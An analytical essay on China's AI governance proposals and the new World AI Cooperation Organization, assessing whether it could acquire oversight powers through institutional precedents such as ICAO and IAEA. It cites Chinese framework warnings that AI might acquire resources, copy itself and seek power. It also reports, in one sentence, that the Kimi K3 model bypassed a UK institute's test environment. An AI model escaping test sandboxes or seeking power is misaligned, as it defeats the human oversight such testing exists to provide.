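Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. China's UN ambassador sent the text to the Secretary-General five days after the forum ended (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, proposes a testing and assessment system "based on AI risk levels", with management that varies by level and category. It does not suggest who would set the levels or run the tests. It calls on developers to make AI more predictable, keep it under human control and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Such systems would be easier to monitor, but the Initiative does not appoint anyone to monitor them.

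The Initiative also asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty, mainly to protect countries that buy AI from foreign suppliers. It says companies that sell AI abroad should obey local laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. These clauses do not mention international inspectors, although a separate call for "full respect for differences in policies and practices" would give a government some grounds for turning inspectors away.

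Of these proposals, the Initiative comes closest to global oversight. In its last sentence, China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI and coordinate work on major security issues. The Initiative doesn't define "govern" there, so the institution could be anything from an inspectorate to a yearly conference. WAICO is an awkward fit for this role because it is outside the UN system.

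### The Action Plan of 2025

Li Qiang announced the Action Plan on the day he proposed WAICO. The plan covers safety in more detail than the news accounts of his speech do. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes that the White House had released its own AI plan a few days earlier.

Most of the safety proposals in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) are in point 10, which calls for timely risk assessment, a "risk testing and evaluation system", and tiered management. It also calls for governments and others to share information about AI threats and develop emergency responses. These would be a reasonable starting list of duties for an international safety body. But nearly every sentence begins with "We need to", and "we" could mean any government, company or institute that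 agrees with the plan.

Other points in the plan do name institutions or countries. Point 8 supports the ITU, ISO and IEC on standards, and point 9 makes public bodies responsible for regularly assessing the AI they use in services such as health care. Point 11 makes the UN "the main channel" for digital governance and backs its scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Point 12 encourages the leading AI countries to build platforms for recognizing one another's safety assessments. The plan does not mention WAICO.

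WAICO's founding agreement, a year later, has clear counterparts to the supply-and-demand events and training programmes in point 12, the open-source work in point 5 and the standards work in point 8. Magliveras's account of the agreement includes no counterpart to the threat information and emergency response in point 10. Members could perhaps fit mutual recognition of safety assessments, and even a shared testing method, under the function of aligning standards. Either China didn't propose the remaining tasks for the treaty or other governments removed them, and the public record doesn't show which.

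### China's safety frameworks at home

Chinese experts had written about losing control of AI well before WAICO existed. In September 2024 TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework is a technical guide to risks and remedies, not a law. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

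Version 2.0 of TC260's framework, published in September 2025, adds that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it seeks power. It also adds the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describe TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body. They read version 2.0 as evidence of growing concern over loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

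TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the whole series as a way of carrying out the 2023 Initiative. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes that the new version warns AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), she writes that the United States and China should slow their race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly.

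The framework is much more specific about responsibility than the international proposals. CCTV's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that government departments are to improve rules and standards and strengthen monitoring and assessment, while companies are to build safety into every stage from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, told CCTV that the framework combines companies' self-assessments, checks by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators.

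A regulator's spot check would count as verification if the law required companies to admit inspectors. China therefore has some of the verification tools that WAICO lacks, though its system is still incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, told CCTV that the country urgently needs routine professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

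The regulator has also begun writing rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times describes joint guidelines from May 2026 that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks and leave the final decision with the user.

The international provisions of these frameworks are thin by comparison. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* promotes shared best practices, open platforms and dialogue between countries. Li Yangchun described the international provisions of version 3.0 similarly and mentioned support for AI skills in the Global South. None of these measures would oblige Beijing to tell another government if a Chinese company failed a domestic spot check.

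### Xi's speech and the Chair's Statement

In his speech of 17 July 2026, Xi brought loss of control into China's highest-level diplomacy on AI. The text is in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. He also said that "we" must make AI's "oversight and governance precise and effective" and keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

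Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She is unsure whether he meant it as Western safety researchers do, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change now that Chinese models are nearing the frontier. But she says China still places only modest requirements on general-purpose models themselves and concentrates on how people use them.

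Xi discussed WAICO in a different part of the speech, just before China's offers of training and technology. The full text gives WAICO no role in early warning or emergency response.

The Chair's Statement, issued the same day, is more specific about frontier AI than anything else China has presented at this series of international meetings. A chair's statement is normally the host's account of a conference, and it doesn't bind the governments that attended. Point 8 covers the threat advanced models pose to critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids. It calls on "global leading AI enterprises" to develop models with prudence, fit them with guardrails and deploy them safely. The request applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as much as DeepSeek, but no one is responsible for checking whether they comply.

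Point 9 calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, along with ways to trace their behaviour and raise alerts. Point 10 calls for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale". It covers misuse by terrorists and criminals, so it would apply poorly to an AI agent that escaped a company's tests without any malicious user. Neither point names an organization to carry out these measures.

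The statement discusses WAICO after its fifteen points, in a closing passage about bridging the AI divide. WAICO is to help countries of the Global South develop AI and strengthen their capacity in "innovation, application and governance". Training in governance could include safety. But the chair gave WAICO no task related to frontier models, agents or global emergencies, all of which the conference had just discussed.

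### Two pieces of evidence on the other side

One Chinese scholar did connect WAICO with risk. In CCTV's *2026世界人工智能大会推动AI全球治理从倡议驶向行动* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy dean of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, said that the Chair's Statement stood out for its emphasis on risk prevention and emergency response. Xiao also said that WAICO puts into institutional form China's view that AI's global challenges need global cooperation. These remarks show that Xiao considers safety a natural subject for WAICO, but Xiao did not identify a task for it. In the same report, Yao Xu of Fudan University stressed the Global South and capacity building, with shared safety solutions as one element.

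The plan China's economic planning agency published that day is more substantial evidence. According to Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, it proposes a joint mechanism for AI safety governance and cooperation on sharing information about cyber threats and responding to emergencies. Trivium China regards the plan as WAICO's to-do list, although the plan does not name the organization. That reading has become a little more plausible since July, because a November commentary in Guangming Daily reports that the same agency is working to get the organization running.

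If WAICO took over the cyber-threat exchange, it would gain its first practical work on frontier risk. Models that can find and exploit software flaws are already a concern for every member, since they could be used to attack power grids. The exchange would probably resemble the voluntary hotline discussed earlier, because the reported wording is about cooperation and creates no duty to disclose.

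### Who is to do what

| Task | Document | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI and grade it by risk | Initiative, 2023 | None named |
| Keep AI under human control | Initiative, 2023 | Developers |
| Govern AI internationally | Initiative, 2023 | A possible new institution within the UN framework |
| Test AI, share threat information, prepare emergency responses | Action Plan, 2025, point 10 | None named |
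| Write technical standards | Action Plan, 2025, point 8 | ITU, ISO, IEC, national standards bodies and industry |
| Recognize one another's safety assessments | Action Plan, 2025, point 12 | Leading AI countries |
| Prevent loss of control | Framework 2.0, 2025 | Addressed to China's own AI sector |
| Assess models, verify the results, make spot checks | Framework 3.0, 2026 | Companies, third parties and Chinese regulators |
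| Set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Xi's speech, 2026 | "We", with no body named |
| Develop frontier models prudently, with guardrails | Chair's Statement, 2026, point 8 | Leading AI companies |
| Respond to crises caused by terrorist or criminal misuse | Chair's Statement, 2026, point 10 | None named |
| Share cyber-threat information and cooperate in emergencies | Economic planning agency's plan, 2026 | None named |
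| Carry out practical cooperation and capacity building | Foreign ministry remarks, 9 November 2026 | WAICO |

The entries for Framework 2.0 and 3.0 concern China's domestic system and are in the table only for comparison. Most of the international safety tasks with a named actor involve companies or governments managing their own conduct. The proposals name no body for the tasks that would need a shared institution, such as emergency response.

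Guo Jiakun's remarks of 9 November are the most recent official description of WAICO's work. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, he spoke of letting every country share AI's "opportunities and dividends" and did not mention risk. The omission proves little by itself, since a spokesman answering a question about ratification had no particular reason to list every task, but it matches the Chair's Statement four months earlier.

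### The essay in Qiushi

A few days after Guo's remarks, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI improves very rapidly, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays Sheehan's judgement that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk.

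The essay also marks a change from July. The day before Xi's speech, the Party's top theory journal published a piece that, according to Arcesati, leaned towards a broad idea of human control, including the preservation of human judgement and power. By November the journal was discussing the scenario that most worries Western safety researchers.

It is less clear how much the essay, which discusses human extinction, reveals about policy. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view, as jacquesthibs notes, and it doesn't call for slower development. The Guangming Daily commentary on WAICO, published the same week, discussed open doors for developing countries. It acknowledged that AI carries risks that no country can escape alone, but the danger it described was that "decoupling" between countries would make those risks worse.

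### Why the risk language and the mandate differ

The negotiations were private, so any explanation has to rest on indirect evidence. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

China may believe that each government should decide how to regulate the AI companies on its territory. It has consistently used the language of sovereignty since 2023, before the current debate over inspecting laboratories became urgent. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that China asked countries to control risks "in light of their national conditions". Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the cyberspace regulator's July initiative on AI agents has a section on respecting diverse governance models.

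China accepts outside scrutiny elsewhere, which weakens this explanation. International inspectors visit its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and FATF's evaluators have reviewed its controls on money laundering. A sovereign state can consent to inspection, so sovereignty cannot by itself explain why China has not consented here. The appeal to sovereignty would look like a pretext if China backed compulsory checks on American laboratories while refusing them for its own, and sincere if China rejected checks on foreign companies that would not burden Chinese ones.

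There is fairly good evidence that China is wary of foreign access because inspectors could learn how Chinese developers train their models, or governments could use safety rules to slow those developers down. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has dismissed some Western warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic advocates. Yet China's standards allow developers to commission third-party assessments, which suggests that China accepts outside checks when it controls the arrangements.

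But this explanation applies less well to WAICO than to a deal with Washington. The United States and its companies are outside the organization, and many members depend on Chinese technology. A Kenyan or Laotian official reading a safety report threatens commercial secrets less than an American one would, although WAICO's staff could leak. China also tolerates more outside testing than this suspicion suggests, because its companies publish so many models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August 2026, and the model bypassed the institute's test environment. But published weights do not reveal a company's training records or unreleased models, which an inspectorate would most want to see.

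An offer to let foreign experts examine a Chinese developer's unreleased model would be evidence of a different attitude, especially if Washington offered the same. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) argues that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The memo comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of extinction from AI. The memo's argument weakens the idea that China is purely defensive but does not settle the matter, because a country can want to coordinate and still refuse inspections.

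WAICO needs to attract members, and governments that want cheap models and training might avoid an organization that looked like a regulator. Chinese officials have consistently advertised WAICO in these terms. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the core purpose of the Initiative, the yearly conference and the proposed organization was to build consensus and create a non-discriminatory environment (China Daily, 2026). Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that developing countries are priced out of the best American models and wary of following rules made in institutions they did not build.

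This accounts well for what WAICO offers, but less well for what it omits. A duty that applied only to frontier developers would require nothing of most members, because they have no such developers. Laos and Togo would gain information about models they might buy, and China would bear most of the burden. Smaller governments might still fear that reporting rules for frontier companies would later spread to their own ministries. The explanation would be wrong if several of them asked for safety reporting during the negotiations and China refused.

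China's official position is that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance. Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026) reports that a Chinese envoy repeated this in Vienna in April 2026, and the Chair's Statement gives the UN "the central role". On this view, WAICO supports the UN process and should not duplicate it.

The official explanation would be more convincing if China had asked the UN to provide the missing oversight. The proposals above support the Global Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel only in their present roles, without oversight powers. The 2023 sentence about a UN institution to govern AI remains the most ambitious, but the later documents don't develop it. China's conduct in the 2027 review of the panel's terms will be a useful test. Proposing a duty to report serious accidents to a UN body would make the official explanation much stronger, while opposing one would make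 China's deference to the UN look like a way to leave the oversight undone.

Another, more mundane possibility is that different parts of the Chinese government were doing different jobs. The foreign ministry handled the treaty, the economic planning agency wrote the cooperation plan, and the internet regulator oversees the safety frameworks. The experts who write about power-seeking AI may have had little say in an organization that other departments saw as a tool of development policy. Timing could also have contributed, since Li proposed WAICO a year before Xi spoke publicly about loss of control in AI.

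Of these explanations, the need to attract members seems to account best for WAICO's emphasis on training and technology, and wariness of foreign access seems to account best for the absence of inspection. The second judgement is less secure because most of the evidence for it concerns China's dealings with the United States. WAICO's first working groups may provide evidence about the organization itself. If the internet regulator sends its model testers to Shanghai along with the diplomats, the gap between the safety frameworks and the organization will have begun to narrow.

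## Whether it could acquire oversight powers later

WAICO could acquire oversight powers if its member governments agreed to create them. Aviation and nuclear agencies gained much of their authority to inspect long after they began. WAICO's purpose covers AI risk, its Council can create new bodies, and international law gives organizations some powers that their treaties never mention, but together these facts put no duty on any government or company.

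### A purpose wide enough to grow into

A narrow purpose can stop an organization from taking on new powers. The Universal Postal Union, for example, could not plausibly start testing AI models, however many of its members wanted it to. WAICO's purpose of addressing AI risks is broad enough to avoid this problem, at least for civilian AI.

But such a broad purpose supports almost any policy. One government could cite it in favour of compulsory incident reports, and another in favour of giving open models to every hospital, on the theory that countries are safer when they understand the technology.

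### An evaluation centre without a treaty change

Magliveras notes that Articles 5(3) and 6(1) allow the Council to establish subsidiary bodies as necessary. This is probably WAICO's most useful power for anyone who wants it to work on frontier risk. The Council could set up a centre to evaluate AI models, hire testers and publish their findings, all without amending the agreement.

The centre could start with open models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, which two or three servers with eight advanced chips each could hold. Serious testing takes more computing power because evaluators run a model thousands of times, but an organization of 38 states could probably afford it.

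But the supply of open models may not last. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should be able to download their models' weights. The heads of Chinese AI labs, however, reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. If Beijing did restrict downloads, the centre might need permission to test models it could once have downloaded.

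The centre would need permission to access unreleased models in any case, and the Council could not change that by writing a right of access into the centre's rules. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered a related question in 1954. The UN General Assembly had created a tribunal to settle disputes with UN staff, and some governments objected that a body the Assembly had created could not bind the Assembly. The Court upheld the tribunal because the Charter let the Assembly regulate its relations with staff.

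A subsidiary body can therefore do work its parent cannot, such as judging cases, and be independent of it. That is encouraging for an evaluation centre, which would need protection from members who disliked its results. But the tribunal dealt only with the UN's own employees, so authority over companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot would have to come from something other than the Council's power to organize its own work.

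### Implied powers and the murder of a mediator

An international organization's implied powers are those it holds without an express grant because its functions require them. The leading case began in September 1948, when members of Lehi, an armed Zionist group, killed the UN mediator Count Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a government responsible for such a death, although no clause of the UN Charter gave it that right.

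In its 1949 opinion on Reparation for Injuries, the International Court of Justice said that the UN could claim reparation for injuries to its agents. Member states had given the UN tasks that required it to send people to dangerous places, and those people could not serve it independently if they had to rely on their own governments for protection. The Court held that the UN has powers conferred on it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

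The same reasoning would give WAICO a right to ask for information about dangerous models. Its members have committed to addressing AI risks, they can't do so without that information, and only developers and their home governments have it.

This argument has two serious problems. First, the Court recognized a power that the UN needed for its duties, whereas WAICO can run training courses, match buyers with suppliers and align standards without access to laboratories. Second, the 1949 opinion let the UN enforce an obligation that states already had towards it. WAICO's members have accepted no known obligation about frontier models that it could enforce, even if it had an implied right to do so.

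Judge Green Hackworth, who dissented from part of the opinion, wanted a stricter rule, under which implied powers could only help to carry out powers that the treaty expressly granted. The argument for WAICO would fail under that rule, because none of its known functions is specifically about risk. But the Court later took a broader view. In its 1962 opinion on Certain Expenses, about the cost of peacekeeping, it presumed that an action was within the UN's powers if it was appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes. WAICO's supporters would rely on this opinion, because their argument rests on the organization's purpose.

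The later history of peacekeeping supports their case less. The force in Egypt entered with Egypt's consent and left in 1967 after Egypt withdrew it. France and the Soviet Union kept refusing to pay for operations they considered unlawful. The Court's broad reading allowed the UN to offer peacekeepers, but a government could still turn them away, and the same would be true of a WAICO evaluation centre.

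### The limit of an organization's own field

The Court set a limit on implied powers in 1996. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, including the WHO's own constitution. The Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three, because the question fell outside the WHO's activities. The WHO can prepare doctors for the effects of a nuclear explosion, but those effects are the same whether or not the attack was lawful. The Court based its decision on the "principle of speciality", under which states give each organization powers for a particular field.

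AI safety is much closer to WAICO's field than the law of war was to the WHO's, so the 1996 opinion would not rule out all WAICO work on frontier risk. But it would weigh heavily against any attempt to examine military systems, which Article 3 excludes.

Governments opposed to the evaluation centre could also draw on the Court's point that the WHO belongs to a UN system in which other bodies deal with the use of force and arms control. They could argue that the UN's scientific panel already assesses AI risks and that WAICO's agreement calls for convergence with the UN process. This objection is weaker because WAICO is outside the UN system, but diplomats would probably raise it anyway.

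A court is unlikely to settle a dispute over WAICO's powers. Only the UN's main organs and bodies that the General Assembly has authorized can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and WAICO has no known authorization. The Council would probably interpret its own powers, and a government that disagreed could refuse to cooperate.

### How aviation audits and nuclear safeguards grew

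The argument has better support in history than in legal doctrine. ICAO existed for half a century before it audited any state. In 1992 the United States began checking whether foreign aviation authorities met ICAO's standards, and it restricted flights by airlines from countries that failed. ICAO began offering its own assessments in 1996, but only to states that asked, and it kept the results confidential. The heads of national aviation authorities called for regular compulsory audits in 1997, and ICAO's Assembly approved them by resolution the next year, without an amendment to the Chicago Convention.

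WAICO's Council could pass a resolution similar to ICAO's of 1998. But ICAO's audits tested states against safety standards that already applied to them under the Convention, and WAICO has no binding standards yet. Out of respect for states' sovereignty, the 1998 resolution also urged each state to consent to the audits by signing a memorandum with ICAO. States had a strong reason to sign, since the likely alternative was an American inspection that put their airlines' routes at risk. No government is putting similar pressure on WAICO's members.

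Nuclear safeguards expanded after the IAEA failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site where the agency had been regularly checking declared material. The agency had concentrated on confirming what governments reported, and Iraq had not reported the programme.

The IAEA's staff then divided their proposed reforms by whether existing agreements allowed them. Some were allowed, such as taking swabs for traces of nuclear material at places inspectors could visit. Others, including wider access to undeclared locations, needed new consent from states. The agency's Board turned these into a model Additional Protocol in 1997, and each state decides whether to sign one. More than 140 have brought a protocol into force. Iran signed but never ratified, and Brazil, a WAICO signatory, has long declined to sign.

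The IAEA's experience is the most useful guide for WAICO. An organization can extend its existing powers only so far before it needs its members to grant new ones. The IAEA could extend its powers much further than WAICO could because its inspectors already had a legal right to enter nuclear plants.

ICAO and the IAEA both succeeded in gaining oversight powers, so predictions of WAICO's future based on them alone will be too optimistic. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol on inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

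### What amending the agreement would take

Magliveras describes no amendment clause, so it is unclear what vote and how many ratifications a change would need. If the agreement has no such clause, the Vienna Convention's default rule lets all parties take part in negotiating an amendment, which binds only those that accept it.

Founding treaties differ on whether a majority can impose new duties on all members. Under the IAEA's Statute, an amendment binds all members once two-thirds of them have accepted it, and a member that dislikes the change may leave. Under the constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency, an amendment that adds obligations binds only the members that accept it. WAICO's emphasis on sovereign equality suggests that its members would prefer the FAO's rule for anything like an inspection duty.

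Amending the charter to add oversight powers could take a very long time. The IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge its Board in 1999, and a quarter of a century later too few had ratified it for it to take effect. WAICO's growth would make an amendment harder. Chatham House reports that a Chinese official said privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership vastly. If an amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members, it would require 26 states in an organization of 38 and 67 in an organization of 100.

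A separate protocol would be easier, because willing members could sign it without waiting for the others. It would provide little oversight of frontier AI unless China joined, since nearly all of the members' frontier developers are Chinese.

Members could also create a modest oversight power without a treaty by promising to let experts from other members review how they regulate AI companies, and by agreeing in advance that no government could block publication of the reviews. FATF's members accept similar reviews of their measures against money laundering. WAICO's reviews would need a common standard and serious consequences for members that refuse to take part, and it has neither at present.

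| Step | Consent it needs | Would it be an oversight power? |
|---|---|---|
| Test published models and report the results | A Council decision and a budget | No, because nobody has to cooperate |
| Collect incident reports from willing companies | A Council decision, and each company's choice to report | No |
| Review members' AI regulators | A promise from each member to take part and accept publication | Yes, assessment |
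| Require governments to report serious AI incidents | An amendment or protocol | Yes, a reporting duty |
| Examine unreleased models | An amendment or protocol, and national laws that make developers admit the examiners | Yes, verification |

### Could it write binding rules?

Magliveras expects the largest legal role for WAICO. He thinks that if it produced binding principles and guidelines, the UN could hardly ignore them and might have to invite WAICO itself to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, separately from its member states. If the UN's scientific panel ever had to draft a legal instrument on AI, he expects WAICO's work would be one of its main foundations.

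The WHO can make binding rules without a new treaty each time, because its assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time. Under its health regulations, governments must notify the WHO of certain outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. An equivalent rule for AI accidents would give WAICO an oversight power. But the WHO's constitution explicitly grants the authority to adopt regulations in two articles, and Magliveras cites no such clause for WAICO. The UN's panel also has no mandate to draft law, so his scenario requires new decisions by both the UN and WAICO.

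According to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, China's Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute lists several tasks for WAICO, including common rules for classifying the risks of large models and joint responses to cross-border AI attacks. A shared classification would be useful groundwork for oversight, since governments can't require reports on high-risk models until they agree which models those are.

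This list is not a reliable guide to the mandate, because the functions that Magliveras describes are much more general and the institute does not speak for the members. PolicyCN's summary also dates the White House's 2025 AI plan to July 2026, which is a reason for caution about its other details. The institute lists the joint governance of extremely dangerous AI, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon, as a possible area of cooperation between the Chinese and American camps, but not as one of WAICO's functions.

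### Supplement to the UN, or a bloc within it

Chinese officials present WAICO as a supplement to the UN, and before the signing CGTN described it as a step in practising multilateralism. Scholars at Chinese universities tend to emphasize representation. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, introduces WAICO as strengthening the Global South's voice in AI governance.

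Asia Society, by contrast, sees WAICO as an initiative on infrastructure and skills that runs alongside the UN track, which had met in Geneva two weeks earlier, rather than within it. A separate body can still supplement the UN, so it matters more whether WAICO would defer to the UN where their work overlapped. Training is a poor test of this, because there is more demand for it than the two could meet together. An evaluation centre would be more revealing, since the UN's panel already assesses AI risks in general. If the official description is accurate, WAICO would probably leave that work to the UN and would not seek oversight powers.

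In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Arindrajit Basu (2026) also expects WAICO to complement China's work at the UN, but he sees more strategy in it. He thinks China will probably use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus and then coordinate positions at the UN. China has worked this way before, on a resolution it sponsored linking AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty. A "Group of Friends" of eighty countries and UN entities, co-chaired by China and Zambia, put the resolution forward, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus in 2024.

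That precedent supports Basu's account of the method, but it also shows that China could use it without WAICO. The Group of Friends has about twice as many members as WAICO's 38 founders, though WAICO would add a permanent staff and a budget. The founders make up about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, too few to win a vote but enough to influence a text that the Assembly wants to adopt by consensus.

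Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed, but two months later 29 states, most of them developing countries, signed the WAICO agreement. He also doubted that these countries would adopt China's state-centred view of technology wholesale, and expected them to work with China, the EU and the United States as it suited them. That broader doubt still looks sound, because signing the agreement does not require them to adopt China's view.

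Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in the CEIAS collection that it is enough for China if WAICO makes China's approach seem normal and members then promote it in more influential forums, without WAICO replacing those forums. If he and Basu are right, WAICO would affect oversight mainly through its members' votes elsewhere. They could press together for a UN inspectorate or help to stop one. A joint WAICO position in the UN's 2027 review of its scientific panel would be good early evidence of which they prefer.

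### A caucus with an address

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026), which appeared a month before the signing, is the most systematic attempt to place WAICO among other institutions. It compares WAICO with 14 AI governance instruments and bodies, from the EU's AI Act to the African Union's AI strategy. The researchers, at Tsinghua University and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, used public documents to code who may join each one, how much institutional structure it has and what it emphasizes.

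The emphasis score is the sum of an instrument's scores on sovereignty, development and openness, minus its scores on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2 and WAICO scored +2. A body that gave full weight to two of the first three themes and none to rights or safety would score +2, and so would one that gave full weight to all three and to safety but none to rights. WAICO's score therefore reveals little about how seriously its founders took AI risk, which matters for oversight.

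The formalization score is easier to interpret. An institution earns one point for each of five features: a published charter, permanent staff, its own budget, a voting procedure and clear membership. WAICO had no founding agreement when it was scored, so it received 1 out of 5, the same as China's 2023 Initiative and a BRICS statement. The agreement now provides for all five features, so WAICO would score 4 or 5 on paper, although none of its institutional machinery is operating.

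A higher score would not give WAICO oversight powers. The scale measures whether an institution can function, and a training agency needs a budget and voting rules as much as an inspectorate does. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, launched in 2020 by mostly advanced economies that share democratic values, scored 4 and has no power to inspect anyone.

Guey and colleagues considered whether WAICO would compete with the Western-led groups, complement the UN or coordinate the Global South. They thought the last fitted the evidence best and described WAICO as "a caucus with an address". They made three predictions that can now be checked against the list of signatories.

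| Prediction | Evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Members will be mainly developing countries that Western-led bodies largely leave out | None of the 37 known signatories belongs to the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies | Correct |
| The founding arrangements will set no political or values test for joining | Article 10 opens membership to all states, though the Council approves applications | Correct on paper |
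| Few members will also belong to the Global Partnership on AI | Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both | Correct |

The Global Partnership merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, which brought its membership to 44 countries. Three of them are among WAICO's 37 known signatories. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Brazil and Serbia among the original signatories, and SESEC's list adds Senegal. A random draw of 37 UN members would include about eight of the 44, so the overlap is small, but it shows that a government can belong to both. India, another member of the Global Partnership, sent a delegation to Shanghai in July but did not sign. It is the only founding BRICS member outside WAICO, according to India's World's *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer prepared with AI assistance.

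The three predictions about who would join and on what terms all held, but they do not show that WAICO is a caucus. A competitor to the Western groups would probably attract the same countries under the same open rule. Telling the two apart requires looking at what members do together. A common position on a UN text would support the caucus reading, while a WAICO safety standard that members adopted in place of Western ones would point to competition.

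A caucus of members could still affect oversight. If they jointly asked China for early warning of dangerous failures in its companies' models, China would find it awkward to refuse. But governments that want cheap models and training from Beijing may not make such a request.
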